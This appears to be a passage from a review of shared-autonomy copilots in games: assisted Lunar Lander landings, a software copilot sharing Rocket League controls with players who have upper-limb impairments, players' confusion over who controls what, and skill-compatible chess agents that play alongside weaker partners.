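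The right tolerance depends on the player. In simulations, τ = 0 was best for a pilot that only signalled the direction of the flags, while about 0.5 was best for pilots that reacted late or sometimes pressed the wrong key. Schaff and Walter (2020), in *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy*, instead used a copilot that adds a correction to the player's input and learns to keep it small. They used the same copilot for all pilots, without adapting it. *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026) applied the same idea to robots and found that such a copilot worked well with pilots whose inputs were delayed or noisy.

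### Restoring the input towards expert play

The value-based copilot needs a reward for the task and, ideally, a player to train with. In *To the Noise and Back*, Yoneda, Sun and colleagues (2023) needed only recordings of good play, which they collected from an expert program. They trained a *diffusion model*, a neural network that learns to remove noise. During training, a program adds random noise to an expert's action in many small steps, and the network learns to predict that noise from the noisy action and the state of the game. The trained network can then start from pure noise and remove it step by step to produce an action the expert might have taken. Many image generators make pictures the same way.

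To make this a copilot, Yoneda and colleagues start from the player's input instead of pure noise. They add noise for only a fraction γ of the steps, then have the network remove it over the same number of steps. The noisy input is

√*s* × player's input + √(1 − *s*) × random noise

where *s* falls from 1 towards 0 as the steps add up. Suppose the player pushes fully left, −1, and the random noise happens to be 0.5. With *s* = 0.64 the result is −0.8 + 0.3 = −0.5, which is still clearly left. The expert would pass the rock on one side or the other and never fly into it, so the network will probably turn this into a proper left turn. With *s* = 0.01 the result is about +0.4, and the player's choice has been lost.

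Raising γ therefore corrects more of the player's mistakes but takes away more of the player's control. In a simple navigation test with two goals, half of the attempts ended at the wrong goal when γ was near 1. In Lunar Lander, success rose with γ up to a point and then fell.

Seventeen people played ten test attempts alone and ten with the copilot, without knowing which was which. With the copilot, their success rate rose from 1.8% (3 landings in 170) to 32.4% (55 in 170), and their crash rate fell from 98% to 61%. They also rated play with the copilot as more helpful, consistent, responsive, collaborative and trustworthy. But a simulated pilot that never pressed anything landed 27% of the time with the copilot, so the players' own inputs may have contributed little to the 32%. Simulated pilots that flew like the expert but with delays or random errors reached about 70%. Real players are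 perhaps harder to help because their mistakes come from a wrong idea of the physics, and the copilot mistakes their consistently wrong inputs for deliberate ones.

### Intervening only when the player is wrong for every goal

Yoneda and colleagues' copilot processes every input, including good ones. McMahan and colleagues added a rule for when to use the copilot. Their version of the game had nine possible landing sites. For each site, the system compares the player's action with the copilot's, using value estimates from an expert program that is given the goal. It uses the copilot's action only if that action is better for all nine sites. The player can therefore steer right, which is sensible if the flags are on the right, but the system replaces an input that would flip the ship over, because that is bad wherever the flags are.

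Eight people each played 90 attempts in each of three conditions, without knowing which they were in:

| | Landed at the goal | Crashed | Ran out of time | Landed elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 14.0% | 85.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Copilot always active | 68.2% | 3.6% | 13.8% | 14.4% |
| Copilot only when better for every goal | 91.7% | 8.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The constant copilot prevented more crashes, but in over a quarter of attempts the ship never landed or landed in the wrong place. Selective help removed nearly all of these failures. It needs a list of possible goals, though in simulations of a robot arm it still worked with guesses in place of the real list. The same type of constant copilot had a success rate of 68% here and 32% in the earlier study, but the players, landing sites and settings were different, so success rates from separate studies aren't comparable.

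### Making the correction in one step

Removing noise gradually takes time. In tests by Sun and colleagues, the diffusion copilot ran its network 14 to 24 times for each input, which took 10 to 19 milliseconds. A frame of Lunar Lander lasts 20 milliseconds, so the copilot just barely finishes within a frame, and people had already played with such copilots. But this leaves little time for anything else, and with a faster game or a larger network the copilot would not finish in time.

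FlashBack replaces the repeated steps with a *consistency model*. Sun and colleagues first train a slow "teacher" network that follows a fixed path from a noisy action to a clean one, without adding randomness. They then train a "student" network to give the same final answer from any two neighbouring points on that path. Every point therefore leads to the same answer, so the student can jump to the end in one step, which takes about 1 to 2 milliseconds.

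FlashBack also treats the player's input as an expert action that is already somewhat noisy, instead of adding noise to it. A setting determines how much noise it assumes. The same input in the same situation therefore always gets the same correction, and random noise can't change a left turn into a right turn. A second version predicts where the player's input would take the ship and uses that direction as a clue to what the player wants.

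Sun and colleagues tested Lunar Lander only with simulated pilots, which were damaged versions of an expert program. The table shows how often each landed successfully:

| Simulated pilot | Alone | Older diffusion copilot | FlashBack | FlashBack with predicted direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Often repeats its last action | 40.0% | 75.7% | 87.7% | 91.0% |
| Sometimes acts at random | 26.0% | 55.7% | 85.0% | 89.0% |
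| Slightly wrong all the time | 16.7% | 73.7% | 94.3% | 94.7% |
| Pushes about half as hard as it should | 75.3% | 92.7% | 80.3% | 79.0% |

FlashBack did better with three of the pilots, but the older copilot was clearly better with the one that pushed too gently, as a cautious beginner might well do. Sun and colleagues also describe the landing pad as fixed. If it was, a copilot could learn where to land without any information from the player, which would make the task easier than the one in the earlier studies.

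The human ratings come from a different task, in which ten people used a handheld controller to make a real robot arm insert pegs into holes. With FlashBack, their success rate rose from 67% to 83% and their average time fell from 28 to 24 seconds. They rated the copilot as more helpful, collaborative and trustworthy than unassisted control, and most preferred it. These results are encouraging, but the task was slow and precise, so they are weak evidence of how the copilot would feel in a fast game.

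### What happens when the help is removed

A player who lands 92% of the time with a copilot may still be unable to land without it, so performance with the copilot and performance alone after practising with it are separate measures. A third measure is the player's *sense of agency*, the feeling of causing what happens in the game. A copilot can improve one of these and harm another.

*Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching* (Srivastava, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2025) studied learning in a simulated car race with 50 people who had never driven on a race track. In some laps, the agent's inputs counted for 80% of the blend with the player's, and one participant said "it was hard for me to know how to improve my driving skills". For a five-minute practice session, the researchers gave some learners full control of the steering, throttle or brake, whichever seemed most learnable for them, and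 kept the 80% blend on the other two. When they drove alone again, these learners cut their lap times by 29 seconds on average, compared with 11 seconds for those who practised without help.

A follow-up, *Proximal State Nudging* (Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), chooses the situations in which a learner practises. It estimates how much the learner can gain from a situation by subtracting the reward they can expect alone from the reward they can expect with help. Suppose help would raise a learner's score from 200 to 210 when they start just above the pad, from −100 to −80 when they start far off to one side, and from 60 to 180 when they start somewhere in between. The differences are 10, 20 and 120, so the third situation is the best place to practise. The first is too easy to teach much, and the second is too hard even with help.

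The copilot then compares several short plans, scoring each by its expected reward and by how much the learner could learn from it. It takes the first action of the best plan and repeats the process. It also helps less where there is more to learn, so that learners can see the results of their own inputs. To do this, it scales its estimate of how much there is to learn to between 0 and 1, then multiplies the usual α by 1 minus that estimate. With α = 0.8 and an estimate of 0.75, the agent's weight falls to 0.2.

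In Lunar Lander, the students were programs trained by reinforcement learning over 300 attempts. Srivastava and colleagues compared their method, Proximal State Nudging, with four baselines: no help, ordinary blending, the value-based copilot of Reddy and colleagues, and Bragg and Brunskill's earlier method, which was designed for learning. This last method overrides the student only after a serious enough mistake, and more often the more serious the mistake is. When they later flew without help, students trained with Proximal State Nudging landed more often than any of the others, including those that had practised alone. They also crashed far less during training than the students that practised alone.

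The human studies used driving instead, with 30 people in a racing task and 30 in a parallel parking task. In each task, ten people practised with Proximal State Nudging, ten with blending at α = 0.8, and ten without help. Everyone drove alone before and after practising.

In racing, Proximal State Nudging improved unassisted lap times about five times as much as blending did. People who practised alone improved their lap times even more, but their driving became less smooth and less like an expert's than the Proximal State Nudging group's, and they had more than twice as many collisions during practice. In parking, Proximal State Nudging improved performance more than either alternative, and up to seven times as much as blending, though the effect was strong mainly when the car started at an unfamiliar angle. Practice was safest with blending.

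The ratios are large partly because people gained so little from blending, and each group had only ten people. The advantage over practising alone was also less consistent for people than for the simulated students. The paper presents its method as a remedy for *skill atrophy*, the gradual loss of ability under assistance, but its participants were learners who practised for two laps or four parking attempts in a session of about an hour. The study found that some kinds of help teach less than others, but it didn't test whether a skilled player gets worse after using a copilot for months.

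| Study | What people did | Performance with help | Performance alone after practice with help | Sense of agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues | Lunar Lander | Yes | No | Only informal questions about the copilot |
| Yoneda and colleagues | Lunar Lander and a variant | Yes | No | No, but rated the copilot |
| McMahan and colleagues | Lunar Lander | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sun and colleagues | Robot peg insertion | Yes | No | No, but rated the copilot |
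| Srivastava and colleagues (2025) | Racing | Yes, to choose what to teach | Yes | No, but rated helpfulness and challenge |
| Srivastava and colleagues (2026) | Racing and parking | Yes, as collisions in practice | Yes | No |

Only McMahan and colleagues came close to measuring the sense of agency. They asked players how much in control they felt and how much they believed their inputs had affected the ship's path. Players rated selective help higher than constant help on both questions, and about the same as playing alone on the second. *Breathe with Me* (2025), a paper on how people come to feel that a robot is part of them, repeats the common finding that more assistance often reduces the sense of agency. Selective help seems to have avoided much of that loss in McMahan and colleagues' experiment, though it was short and had only eight players.

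Corrections that feel like the player's own inputs may hinder learning, though. Srivastava and colleagues warn that people may not be able to tell their own inputs from the copilot's corrections, and may credit a good result to an input that was wrong. If a player underestimates inertia and the copilot brakes for her every time without her noticing, she has no reason to correct her mistake. None of these studies tested whether players learn least from the help that feels most like their own play. A designer could mark each corrected input on the screen, though this would somewhat reduce the feeling of control. The designer could also divide the controls by button, as Rocket League copilots do, so that the player always knows which actions are hers.

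## Rocket League: dividing one car's controls between a player and a copilot

A standard gamepad has two sticks and twelve buttons, and is designed for players who can use two hands and move several fingers quickly at once. Rocket League's default controls put steering on the left stick, braking and accelerating on two triggers, and jumping, boosting and handbraking on three buttons under the right thumb. A player with muscular dystrophy or an amputated hand may be able to use some of these inputs but not all, or not at the same time.

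Players can move an action to a button they can reach, use a controller designed for one hand, or give commands by voice or facial expression. Mascetti and colleagues point out that players still have to manage just as many actions with these tools, and that voice commands can be slower than a button. A copilot takes over some of the actions, so the player has fewer to manage.

### Help from a second person

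Microsoft's Xbox Controller Assist, formerly called Xbox Copilot, links two controllers so that the game treats them as one. It works on Xbox consoles and Windows PCs. Sony's PlayStation 5 has a similar feature, but one of the two controllers must be the Access Controller, which Sony makes for disabled players. An adapter called the Titan Two lets the second person play over the internet, though the set-up is complicated and the connection adds a delay.

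*Shared Control for Game Accessibility* (Ahmetovic, Manzoni and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 14 people who had played with a copilot, acted as one, or helped disabled players find suitable equipment. Most pairs keep the same split of the controls throughout a game, and many agree on it beforehand. One woman finds it very hard to control the camera while doing everything else, so a relative points it at the enemies and she fights them. A blind player works out the split during play and hands over all the controls for sections that would be impossible to play alone.

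The main drawback is that another person has to be available, and usually in the same room. When nobody is available, three interviewees stop playing and three others turn to more accessible games, such as those on a phone. One man had given up on copilots, partly because asking for help every time felt like a burden. An accessibility expert had met people who would rather not play a game than play it with help.

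The interviewers then described a software copilot in general terms. None of the interviewees had used one, but most liked the idea. The experts disagreed about when to use a copilot. One would try ordinary accessibility tools first, then a software copilot, and a human copilot only if neither was available. Another recommends human copilots even to people with other options, because playing together has social benefits. Several interviewees worried that the software would be much better than the player and spoil the game, or that online opponents would call it cheating.

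### Two games controlled by pedalling

Six patients with spinal cord injuries had played with software copilots a few years earlier. *Beyond Fun* (Cimolino, Askari and Graham, 2021) describes two exercise games that they played on a motorized pedalling machine. In Dino Dash, a dinosaur collects eggs, carries them to its nest, and shoots at rivals to make them drop their eggs. In Dozo Quest, a spiky ball rolls through a dungeon and dashes at enemies. In both games, the player pedals to control speed, steers with a stick, and presses a button to attack.

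The researchers adapted these inputs to each player. Two of the six could pedal. For the other four, the motor moved their legs as exercise while the software controlled the character's speed. Players who couldn't use a gamepad could steer with an arcade joystick and attack by biting a switch. If a player couldn't use one of these devices, the software could take over that input too.

All six patients could play both games, according to EQUIS Lab's *Improving Accessibility through Partial Automation*, a summary from the researchers' own laboratory. They liked how much they could personalize the controls, though some found the software's behaviour confusing. The patients also tried a game that came with the pedalling machine and had no partial automation. It gave points only for active pedalling, so four of the six could never score.

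This is good evidence that partial automation can let someone play a game even if they can't provide one of its inputs. But the researchers had to modify each game itself. A player who wants to join friends in Rocket League needs a copilot that works with a commercial game without modifying it.

### How GamePals connects a copilot to an existing game

GamePals, which Mascetti and colleagues presented in January 2026, places a layer of software between the controller and the game. Suppose that the player steers and accelerates and a software copilot does everything else. Each input then passes through five components:

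1. The *command interpreter* reads the player's controller and translates each press into a game action, such as "accelerate". Every player can have a different layout, and two participants in the study accelerated with the A button instead of a trigger.
2. The *game state reader* collects information about the match. In Rocket League, a plug-in reads the position, rotation and velocity of the ball and both cars, the remaining boost fuel, and which refuelling pads are available.
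3. The *game agent* uses this information to choose actions. The researchers used Nexto, a free bot that had learned by reinforcement learning to drive a whole car at a superhuman level. It chooses values for the throttle, steering, three kinds of rotation, jump, boost and handbrake, and GamePals discards those that belong to the player.
4. The *command arbitrator* combines the remaining values with the player's actions. It can use a different rule for each action.
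5. The *virtual controller* sends the result to the game, which can't distinguish it from an ordinary Xbox controller. A separate program hides the real controller, because otherwise the game would receive the player's inputs twice.

When the copilot is human, a second command interpreter replaces the game state reader and the agent. GamePals can therefore add a human copilot to any game that accepts a controller, but a software copilot needs a new game state reader and agent for each game. Rocket League was a convenient choice because a plug-in can read its state and a strong bot already existed. In a game without such a plug-in, the game state reader might have to interpret the picture and sound, which is much harder.

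Nexto receives the state of the match every 15 frames and repeats its last choice in between. At 120 frames a second, that makes eight decisions a second, although Mascetti and colleagues also give a figure of 15. At either rate it reacts quickly, but only to where the car and ball are. It doesn't receive the player's inputs, so unlike the copilots in Lunar Lander, it can't use them to infer what the player wants. It also chooses each jump as if it were steering the car too, but GamePals discards its steering.

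### When both partners steer

Players can also share an action with the copilot, and then the arbitrator's rule matters. The table compares three rules for steering, where −1 is fully left and +1 is fully right:

| Pilot | Copilot | Sum, capped at ±1 | Average | Pilot's input selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | +0.4 | −0.6 | −0.3 | −1 |
| −1 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | −1 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

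Summing and averaging both send the car straight when the pilot and copilot steer equally hard in opposite directions, but they differ when the two aren't in conflict. If the copilot leaves the stick alone and the arbitrator counts that as 0, averaging halves the pilot's turn. Summing allows the full turn, but when both partners correct the car slightly in the same direction, it turns twice as far as either intended. Selecting the pilot's input avoids both problems, but the copilot then can't correct a steering mistake.

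Mascetti and colleagues write that they used the same rules as Xbox Controller Assist, which they describe as adding the two inputs. But according to their technical appendix, the system averaged the inputs for steering, accelerating and braking. The discrepancy matters little for their results, because only one participant shared any of these three actions. The car jumped, boosted or handbraked if either partner pressed the button for that action, so neither could stop the other from jumping.

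### Thirteen players and the controls they kept

The researchers recruited 13 people with upper-limb impairments through associations in and around Milan. Seven had muscular dystrophy. Five had played Rocket League before, and three had played with a human copilot.

Each participant first decided which actions to keep, share or give away, with advice from the session supervisor. They tried out the split with the supervisor as copilot and could change it until they were satisfied, after which it was fixed. They then played two five-minute matches against one of the game's own bots, one with the supervisor as copilot and one with Nexto. The order varied between participants.

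| Action | Player alone | Shared | Copilot alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Accelerating | 9 | 0 | 4 |
| Braking | 5 | 0 | 8 |
| Jumping | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Boosting | 6 | 0 | 7 |
| Handbraking | 2 | 0 | 11 |

Most players kept the actions that decide where the car goes and gave the copilot those that need good timing. Each player kept between one and five actions. Two players only steered, while two others let the copilot steer and controlled the boost and one other action themselves. Players shared an action with the copilot in only 3 of the 78 choices in the table.

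Players had only a quarter of an hour to choose their controls for an unfamiliar game, and four later wished for something different. One had underestimated the importance of boosting and would have kept it, another wanted sole control of the jump, and two would have found it more satisfying to control everything. Another player kept the boost but forgot about it and used it only once in the match with the software. Because that player alone controlled it, Nexto couldn't use it either. These are good reasons to let players change the split between matches, or even during them, which would turn this fixed arrangement into variable autonomy.

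### Seven preferred the person and five the software

All 13 participants completed both matches. Seven said they couldn't have played without a copilot, and the other six thought they could have, but with more difficulty or worse results. Nobody played a match alone, so the study can't show how much either copilot improved their play. But one of the seven had tried Rocket League before without success, which makes that player's answer more convincing.

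Seven participants preferred the human copilot and five preferred the software, while one expressed no preference. The answers look different when the participants are grouped by how much they needed help:

| | Preferred the human | Preferred the software | No preference given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Couldn't have played unaided | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Could have played unaided | 2 | 4 | 0 |

The software was more popular with experienced players, who needed it less. Three of the five people who had played Rocket League before preferred it, compared with two of the eight who hadn't. With so few participants, this difference could be due to chance, but experienced players may also find it easier to understand what a strong bot is doing. All three participants who had played with human copilots before preferred the human, perhaps because they were used to talking during play.

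Neither the scores nor the questionnaires showed a statistically significant difference between the human and software copilots. On average, players lost by 0.38 goals with the human and won by 0.08 with the software. Workload, on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged 45 with the human and 48 with the software. Ratings of competence, autonomy, immersion and ease of control also differed little. The copilots may still have differed in quality, because the researchers had calculated that they needed at least 17 participants to detect even a large difference reliably, and results varied by about three goals from player to player.

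The preferences are hard to generalize because there was only one human copilot, a co-author of the study and doctoral student with moderate experience of Rocket League. He had met the participants only for the study, whereas many players have a relative who knows their habits. He probably also got better at helping over 13 sessions. As supervisor, he handed out the questionnaires after each match, and some people may have been reluctant to criticize him. Everyone had also played with him in the practice matches before the comparison began, which gave him another advantage.

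Participants also had some human help in the software match. They asked the supervisor questions while they played, and one had to check which goal to aim for. Ten of the 13 said they would go on using the software at home, where there might be nobody to answer questions. Each had used it for only a few minutes, so this suggests interest but doesn't show that they would keep using it for months.

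### A copilot that had learned to play alone

The first participant, P1, shared the jump control with each copilot under the same rule, but the jumps were divided very differently. With the human copilot, P1 made 22 of the 35 jumps (63%). With the software copilot, P1 made only 4 of the 76 jumps (5%), and the software made the other 72, or about one every four seconds of the match. P1 felt better supported by the software and preferred it. Designers who want to know how much control a player really has should count what each partner does, as well as asking who is allowed to do it.

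Nexto jumps often because expert players jump to move faster and turn more quickly, as well as to reach high balls. Jumping made sense when Nexto controlled the whole car, but it was less useful when someone else was steering. In one match, the ball was behind the car and the player was reversing towards it. Nexto jumped because a car can turn faster in the air, but the player didn't understand why it had jumped, and the car landed facing the wrong way.

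Another player controlled boosting and jumping while Nexto steered. The player used up fuel boosting towards the ball, so Nexto turned away to fetch more. Both choices were reasonable, but neither partner knew the whole plan. The player couldn't understand why the car was leaving the ball and had no way to tell Nexto to stay.

Nexto also had access to the ball's position even when the camera pointed elsewhere, so it sometimes jumped at a ball that the player couldn't see.

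Sharing the car still often worked well. When one player steered towards the ball, Nexto braked to avoid overshooting it, and the car was in the right place to score once the ball had rolled towards the goal. Mascetti and colleagues distinguish such complementary actions from cases where one partner corrects the other. For example, Nexto braked gently when another player kept accelerating, which that player appreciated, and boosted when a player failed to drive forward. Nexto made both corrections using only its own controls, so it still had considerable influence under a strict split of the buttons.

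Still, the average result suggests that skill at driving a whole car is a poor measure of skill at helping. An agent that plays at a superhuman level finished about even with the game's own bot when the agent had only some of the controls, and a non-expert student did about as well in the same role. Mascetti and colleagues suggest offering several agents with different styles, or one that adapts to the player. Another approach is to train the agent with weaker partners from the start, as researchers have done in chess.

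Some players did benefit from the software's strength. P1 and P2 thought it played better than the human copilot and was more predictable, which let them concentrate on their own part. P2 explained, "I knew what I had to do and what it had to do." A weaker copilot might be easier for beginners to follow but less attractive to players like these, so it makes sense to let players choose the copilot's skill level.

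### Confusion about who did what

Players were confused about who did what even when each button belonged to only one partner. The 2023 study by Cimolino and colleagues helps explain why. Its ten participants, all non-gamers, played two games for about 15 minutes each, using only the spacebar.

Ninja Showdown is a version of rock, paper, scissors in which a sword beats a bomb, a bomb beats a dart and a dart beats a sword. After the opponent reveals a weapon, the player can press the spacebar to use the sword or let the software choose the bomb or the dart. In Spelunky, the software moves an explorer through caves and selects a whip, a rope or a bomb, and the player decides when to use the selected item.

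Both games had a tutorial, and thought bubbles showed what the character was about to do. Nine of the ten players were confused about the controls at some point. The researchers sorted their mistaken beliefs into five types:

| Error | What the player believes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Over-attribution | She controls an action that the software controls | A player thought that the B key made her ninja use the bomb |
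| Under-attribution | She doesn't control an action that she does control | A player expected a bomb, got a sword, and decided that she controlled neither ninja |
| Extra rule | A rule that doesn't exist in the game | Five players thought that their own ninja's thought bubble predicted the opponent's move |
| Overly simple rule | A rule that ignores differences between outcomes | A player knew that the spacebar made the explorer act, but not which action to expect |
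| No rule | Nothing that explains an event | A player knew only about the whip and was alarmed when the explorer threw a bomb |

These beliefs changed how people played. Some tested them by pressing keys to see what happened or by waiting and watching. Others developed superstitions. They pressed the spacebar along with jumps the software was making anyway, or hammered it aimlessly. One woman pressed the left side of the spacebar to make the explorer go left, and felt it sometimes worked.

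Coincidences reinforced such beliefs. Suppose the software chooses the bomb half the time when the player doesn't use the sword. A player who presses B will see a bomb half the time, although the key does nothing. She wants control over the bomb, so she is likely to remember the successes and explain away the failures. Pressing more keys only produces more coincidences. Players learned more when they sometimes left the keyboard alone, because they could see what the software did by itself.

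Frustration made some players study the game more carefully, but others gave up trying to understand it. One hammered the spacebar, believing she would always win, and often didn't notice when she lost. Nearly all the participants said they would have preferred to play without the automation. When the researchers let one of them try Spelunky without it, she couldn't get past the first few platforms and changed her mind. This suggests that assistance shouldn't be judged only by what players say they want, though the researchers tested only one person this way.

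Mascetti and colleagues observed similar mistakes in Rocket League. Four players forgot which actions were theirs, and one of them, who had given the jump control to the copilot, couldn't understand why the car kept jumping. A player who shared the jump control took credit for a good jump that Nexto had made. Another boosted correctly towards the ball and felt at fault when Nexto missed it. One player sometimes stopped playing for a while, much as some of the non-gamers had stopped to watch.

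The human copilot also confused players at times, because they misread his actions or didn't expect them. Mascetti and colleagues therefore replaced the older term "automation confusion" with "collaboration confusion". But unexplained actions were especially common with the software, while the human copilot could explain his. After using the handbrake, for example, he told the player he had done it to turn the car around faster.

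Researchers disagree about whether partners should share buttons to reduce confusion. Mascetti and colleagues cite the 2023 study as evidence against sharing, because players may not know who is supposed to act. But in that study, Cimolino and colleagues recommended letting the player control every action, with the software stepping in when she fails to act.

The evidence doesn't settle whether the controls should be strictly split or shared. Neither arrangement prevents confusion, which occurred with strict splits in both studies and with shared buttons when a player took credit for Nexto's jump. Letting the software step in would at least have fixed the forgotten boost, but it would have to signal clearly each time, or players would have even more reason to misjudge their own part.

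Cimolino's thesis includes a Space Invaders-style game with signals of this kind. A red box surrounds the enemy the copilot is targeting, and a red line marks a laser it is avoiding. One of the Rocket League players similarly suggested arrows to show when the copilot was about to act. This would be hard with Nexto, which produces only its next set of inputs and no description of a longer plan. Players can also misread signals, as happened with the thought bubbles, so designers need to test them with beginners.

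### Conversation and independence

Eight of the 13 Rocket League players said that playing with the human copilot felt more natural because they could talk to him. Mascetti and colleagues sorted the conversations into six kinds: explaining the game, pointing things out, planning, giving orders, encouraging each other, and small talk. The human copilot explained overtime when a match was about to end in a draw, and warned players when the ball was near their goal. Players told him when to jump or boost. One player complained that with the software copilot, "I could only hope" that it would act at the right moment.

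Three players valued the software copilot because they didn't need another person. One of them said, "I was autonomous; I did not have to ask somebody else for help". This meaning of autonomy may explain why the average questionnaire scores for autonomy were nearly equal, at 4.6 out of 7 with the human copilot and 4.7 with the software. A player may have the same choices within a match with either copilot, but the software also lets her play when nobody else is available.

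Players can want both conversation and independence. Two of the eight participants who valued conversation still preferred the software copilot. Participants wanted a software copilot to explain, point things out, discuss plans and take orders, all of which it could do without another person in the room. They didn't ask it for encouragement or small talk. Small talk with the human copilot helped some players feel like a team, but it also distracted a few while driving.

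A language model like the one in the virtual-reality puzzle would be too slow to follow spoken orders like "jump now", but fast enough for instructions that apply for the next minute, such as "jump less" or "leave the boost to me". One player suggested using spare buttons to switch between several prepared styles of help, which would avoid both the delay and the need to speak.

The blind player whom Ahmetovic and colleagues interviewed wanted a copilot to describe the game rather than make the decisions. The player could shoot on command, but asked, "where's the fun in that?" For this player, descriptions could replace some of the help with the controls. A player who can't press the jump button would still need the copilot to press it.

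Conversation with software may not replace a person's company. The woman whose relative controls the camera thought a software copilot would be "fantastic" when nobody was free to help, but she would still choose to play with him when he was available because they enjoy the time together.

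## Tag-team chess: taking over where a partner left off

A strong solo player like Nexto isn't necessarily a strong partner. Chess makes this easier to measure, because players move one at a time and a chess program, or *engine*, can score every position. Suppose an engine and a beginner take turns moving for White. The engine sacrifices White's queen because it has found a checkmate that needs four more exact moves. The beginner, who moves next, doesn't see the plan and plays a sensible-looking move that doesn't follow it, so White has lost its queen for nothing.

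A sacrifice that would win if a chess engine were playing alone can fail when a weaker partner has to take over. A *skill-compatible* agent is a strong agent whose play leaves a weaker partner able to continue well. Hamade and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, built three such agents and tested them in two team versions of chess.

### Leela and Maia

The standard strong player in these tests was Leela Chess Zero (Leela). Its neural network takes in a position, suggests promising moves and estimates the chance of winning. Leela combines this network with *Monte Carlo tree search*, which explores many possible continuations, focusing on the promising ones. Leela learned by playing against itself, following the training method of an earlier program, AlphaZero.

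Leela has become stronger since then. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a new network design that added more than 100 points to Leela's Elo rating, the usual measure of strength in chess. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64% against them, counting a win as one point and a draw as half. With the new design, Leela beat Stockfish, usually the strongest engine, in major computer tournaments.

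The weak players were versions of Maia, a Leela-style engine trained on human games to make the move a person would make, including mistakes. *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, by Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues, describes nine original versions for ratings from 1100 to 1900, trained on over 100 million games from the website Lichess. Maia predicted a person's exact move up to 53% of the time, compared with about 43% for Leela and 38% for Stockfish. Exact prediction is difficult because many positions offer several reasonable moves, and two people with the same rating often choose differently.

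On the same 884,049 test positions, Monroe and colleagues' Maia-3 predicted 57.1% of moves, compared with 51.6% for the original Maia. The project's website, Maia Chess, now offers Maia at ratings from 600 to 2600.

### A coin flip, or a brain and a hand

In *stochastic tag team*, each side has a strong engine and a weak one. Before every move, a fair coin flip determines which of them plays, and they can't consult each other. Control changes hands about every other move, and neither partner can ask for a turn or refuse one.

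The coin flip makes long plans risky. The engine that sacrificed its queen needs four more exact moves, and its chance of making all four itself is (½)⁴, or 1 in 16. In the other 15 cases, the beginner has to find at least one of the moves.

*Hand and brain* divides every move between the partners instead. The brain names a type of piece, such as "knight", and the hand chooses a legal move with any piece of that type. According to the Chess.com guide *Hand And Brain*, the brain can't give any other hint about the move it has in mind. To castle, a move that involves both king and rook, the brain calls "king". The stronger player is usually the brain, and Hamade and colleagues also gave that role to the strong engine.

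The guide gives an example in which the brain should obviously call "queen". Two of the queen's moves are checkmate, but a third is stalemate, which ends the game in a draw. The brain can't rule out the third move, so the result depends on which move the hand picks. The strong engine fully controls about half of the moves in tag team, whereas in hand and brain it names the piece for every move and the weak engine decides how to move it.

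### How a safer move can be better than the best one

Leela evaluates a move on the assumption that strong players will make all the moves that follow, which can mislead it in tag team. Suppose it has two candidate moves, with invented chances of winning. The sharp move gives an 80% chance if White follows it with the one correct continuation, and 20% otherwise. The weak partner would find this continuation 30% of the time. The quiet move gives a 65% chance, and the partner would keep it there 90% of the time. In the other 10%, a mistake would reduce it to 45%.

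Let *V* be the chance of winning if the strong agent makes its side's next move. The partner makes each possible move *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, and the chance of winning after it is *v*ᵢ. Because of the coin flip, the expected chance of winning is

*E* = ½*V* + ½ Σ *p*ᵢ*v*ᵢ

| | Strong agent moves next | Weak partner moves next | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp move | 80% | 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 20 = 38% | 59% |
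| Quiet move | 65% | 0.9 × 65 + 0.1 × 45 = 63% | 64% |

The sharp move is 15 points better in ordinary chess but 5 points worse in tag team. It would be better in tag team too if the partner found the right continuation more than about 47% of the time, or if the coin gave the strong agent more than 62.5% of the moves.

Hamade and colleagues' *expector* agent chooses moves with this kind of calculation. It looks a short way ahead and averages over who might move and what they might play. Maia supplies the probabilities of the weak players' moves, and Leela's network supplies the chances of winning. The example leaves out the opponents' reply, which is uncertain because their team also has a weak player.

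The expector can make a similar calculation in hand and brain, except that it chooses a piece type instead of a move. Suppose the hand in the stalemate example would checkmate 90% of the time and stalemate 10% of the time. Calling "queen" is then worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95 points. If the side also had a rook, and every rook move kept a 97% chance of winning, "rook" would be the better call, even though it gives up an immediate checkmate.

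The *tree* agent instead takes an ordinary search, which covers the moves that strong players would consider, and adds the moves that Maia expects from a weak player. It therefore rates a line lower if the line depends on the partner finding a difficult move. This search can reveal problems further ahead than the expector's short calculation, but the number of possible continuations grows quickly.

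The *attuned* agent trains by reinforcement learning on the team game, so it learns to avoid moves that often lead its partner into trouble. A designer who wants to help players of a different strength can give the expector a different model of the partner, but would probably have to retrain the attuned agent.

### Better in a team and worse alone

Hamade and colleagues matched teams led by their agents against teams led by Leela, with the same kind of weak engine as partners on both sides. Their agents' teams had a *win share* (counting a draw as half a win) of up to about 66% in tag team and 60% in hand and brain, where equally good teams would each score 50%. But the same agents lost heavily to Leela at ordinary chess, without partners.

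A 66% score equals an Elo advantage of about 115 points, and a 60% score about 70 points. Taking the partner into account therefore helped a tag team about as much as the new network design helped Leela in ordinary chess. The comparison is rough, because an Elo difference applies only to the game where it was measured.

Some of the agents' weakness in ordinary chess probably comes from the same habits that help their teams. An agent that avoids the sharp move gives up 15 points whenever it will make the next move itself. An agent that expects some of its opponents to make mistakes will also choose moves that a strong opponent can easily answer. The smaller gain in hand and brain may reflect the brain's limited influence, since it chooses among at most six piece types and can't stop the hand from making a bad move with the right piece.

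### Tricking opponents and helping partners

An agent can achieve a high win share by taking advantage of the weak player on the other team as well as by being a good partner, so Hamade and colleagues divide the gain into three parts. *Tricking* means leaving the weak opponent in a position where a mistake is likely. *Helping* means leaving the weak partner in a position where a mistake is unlikely or does little harm. *Indirect effects* are gains that don't come through either weak player's immediate reply, as when a calmer position reduces the risk of mistakes for the rest of the game.

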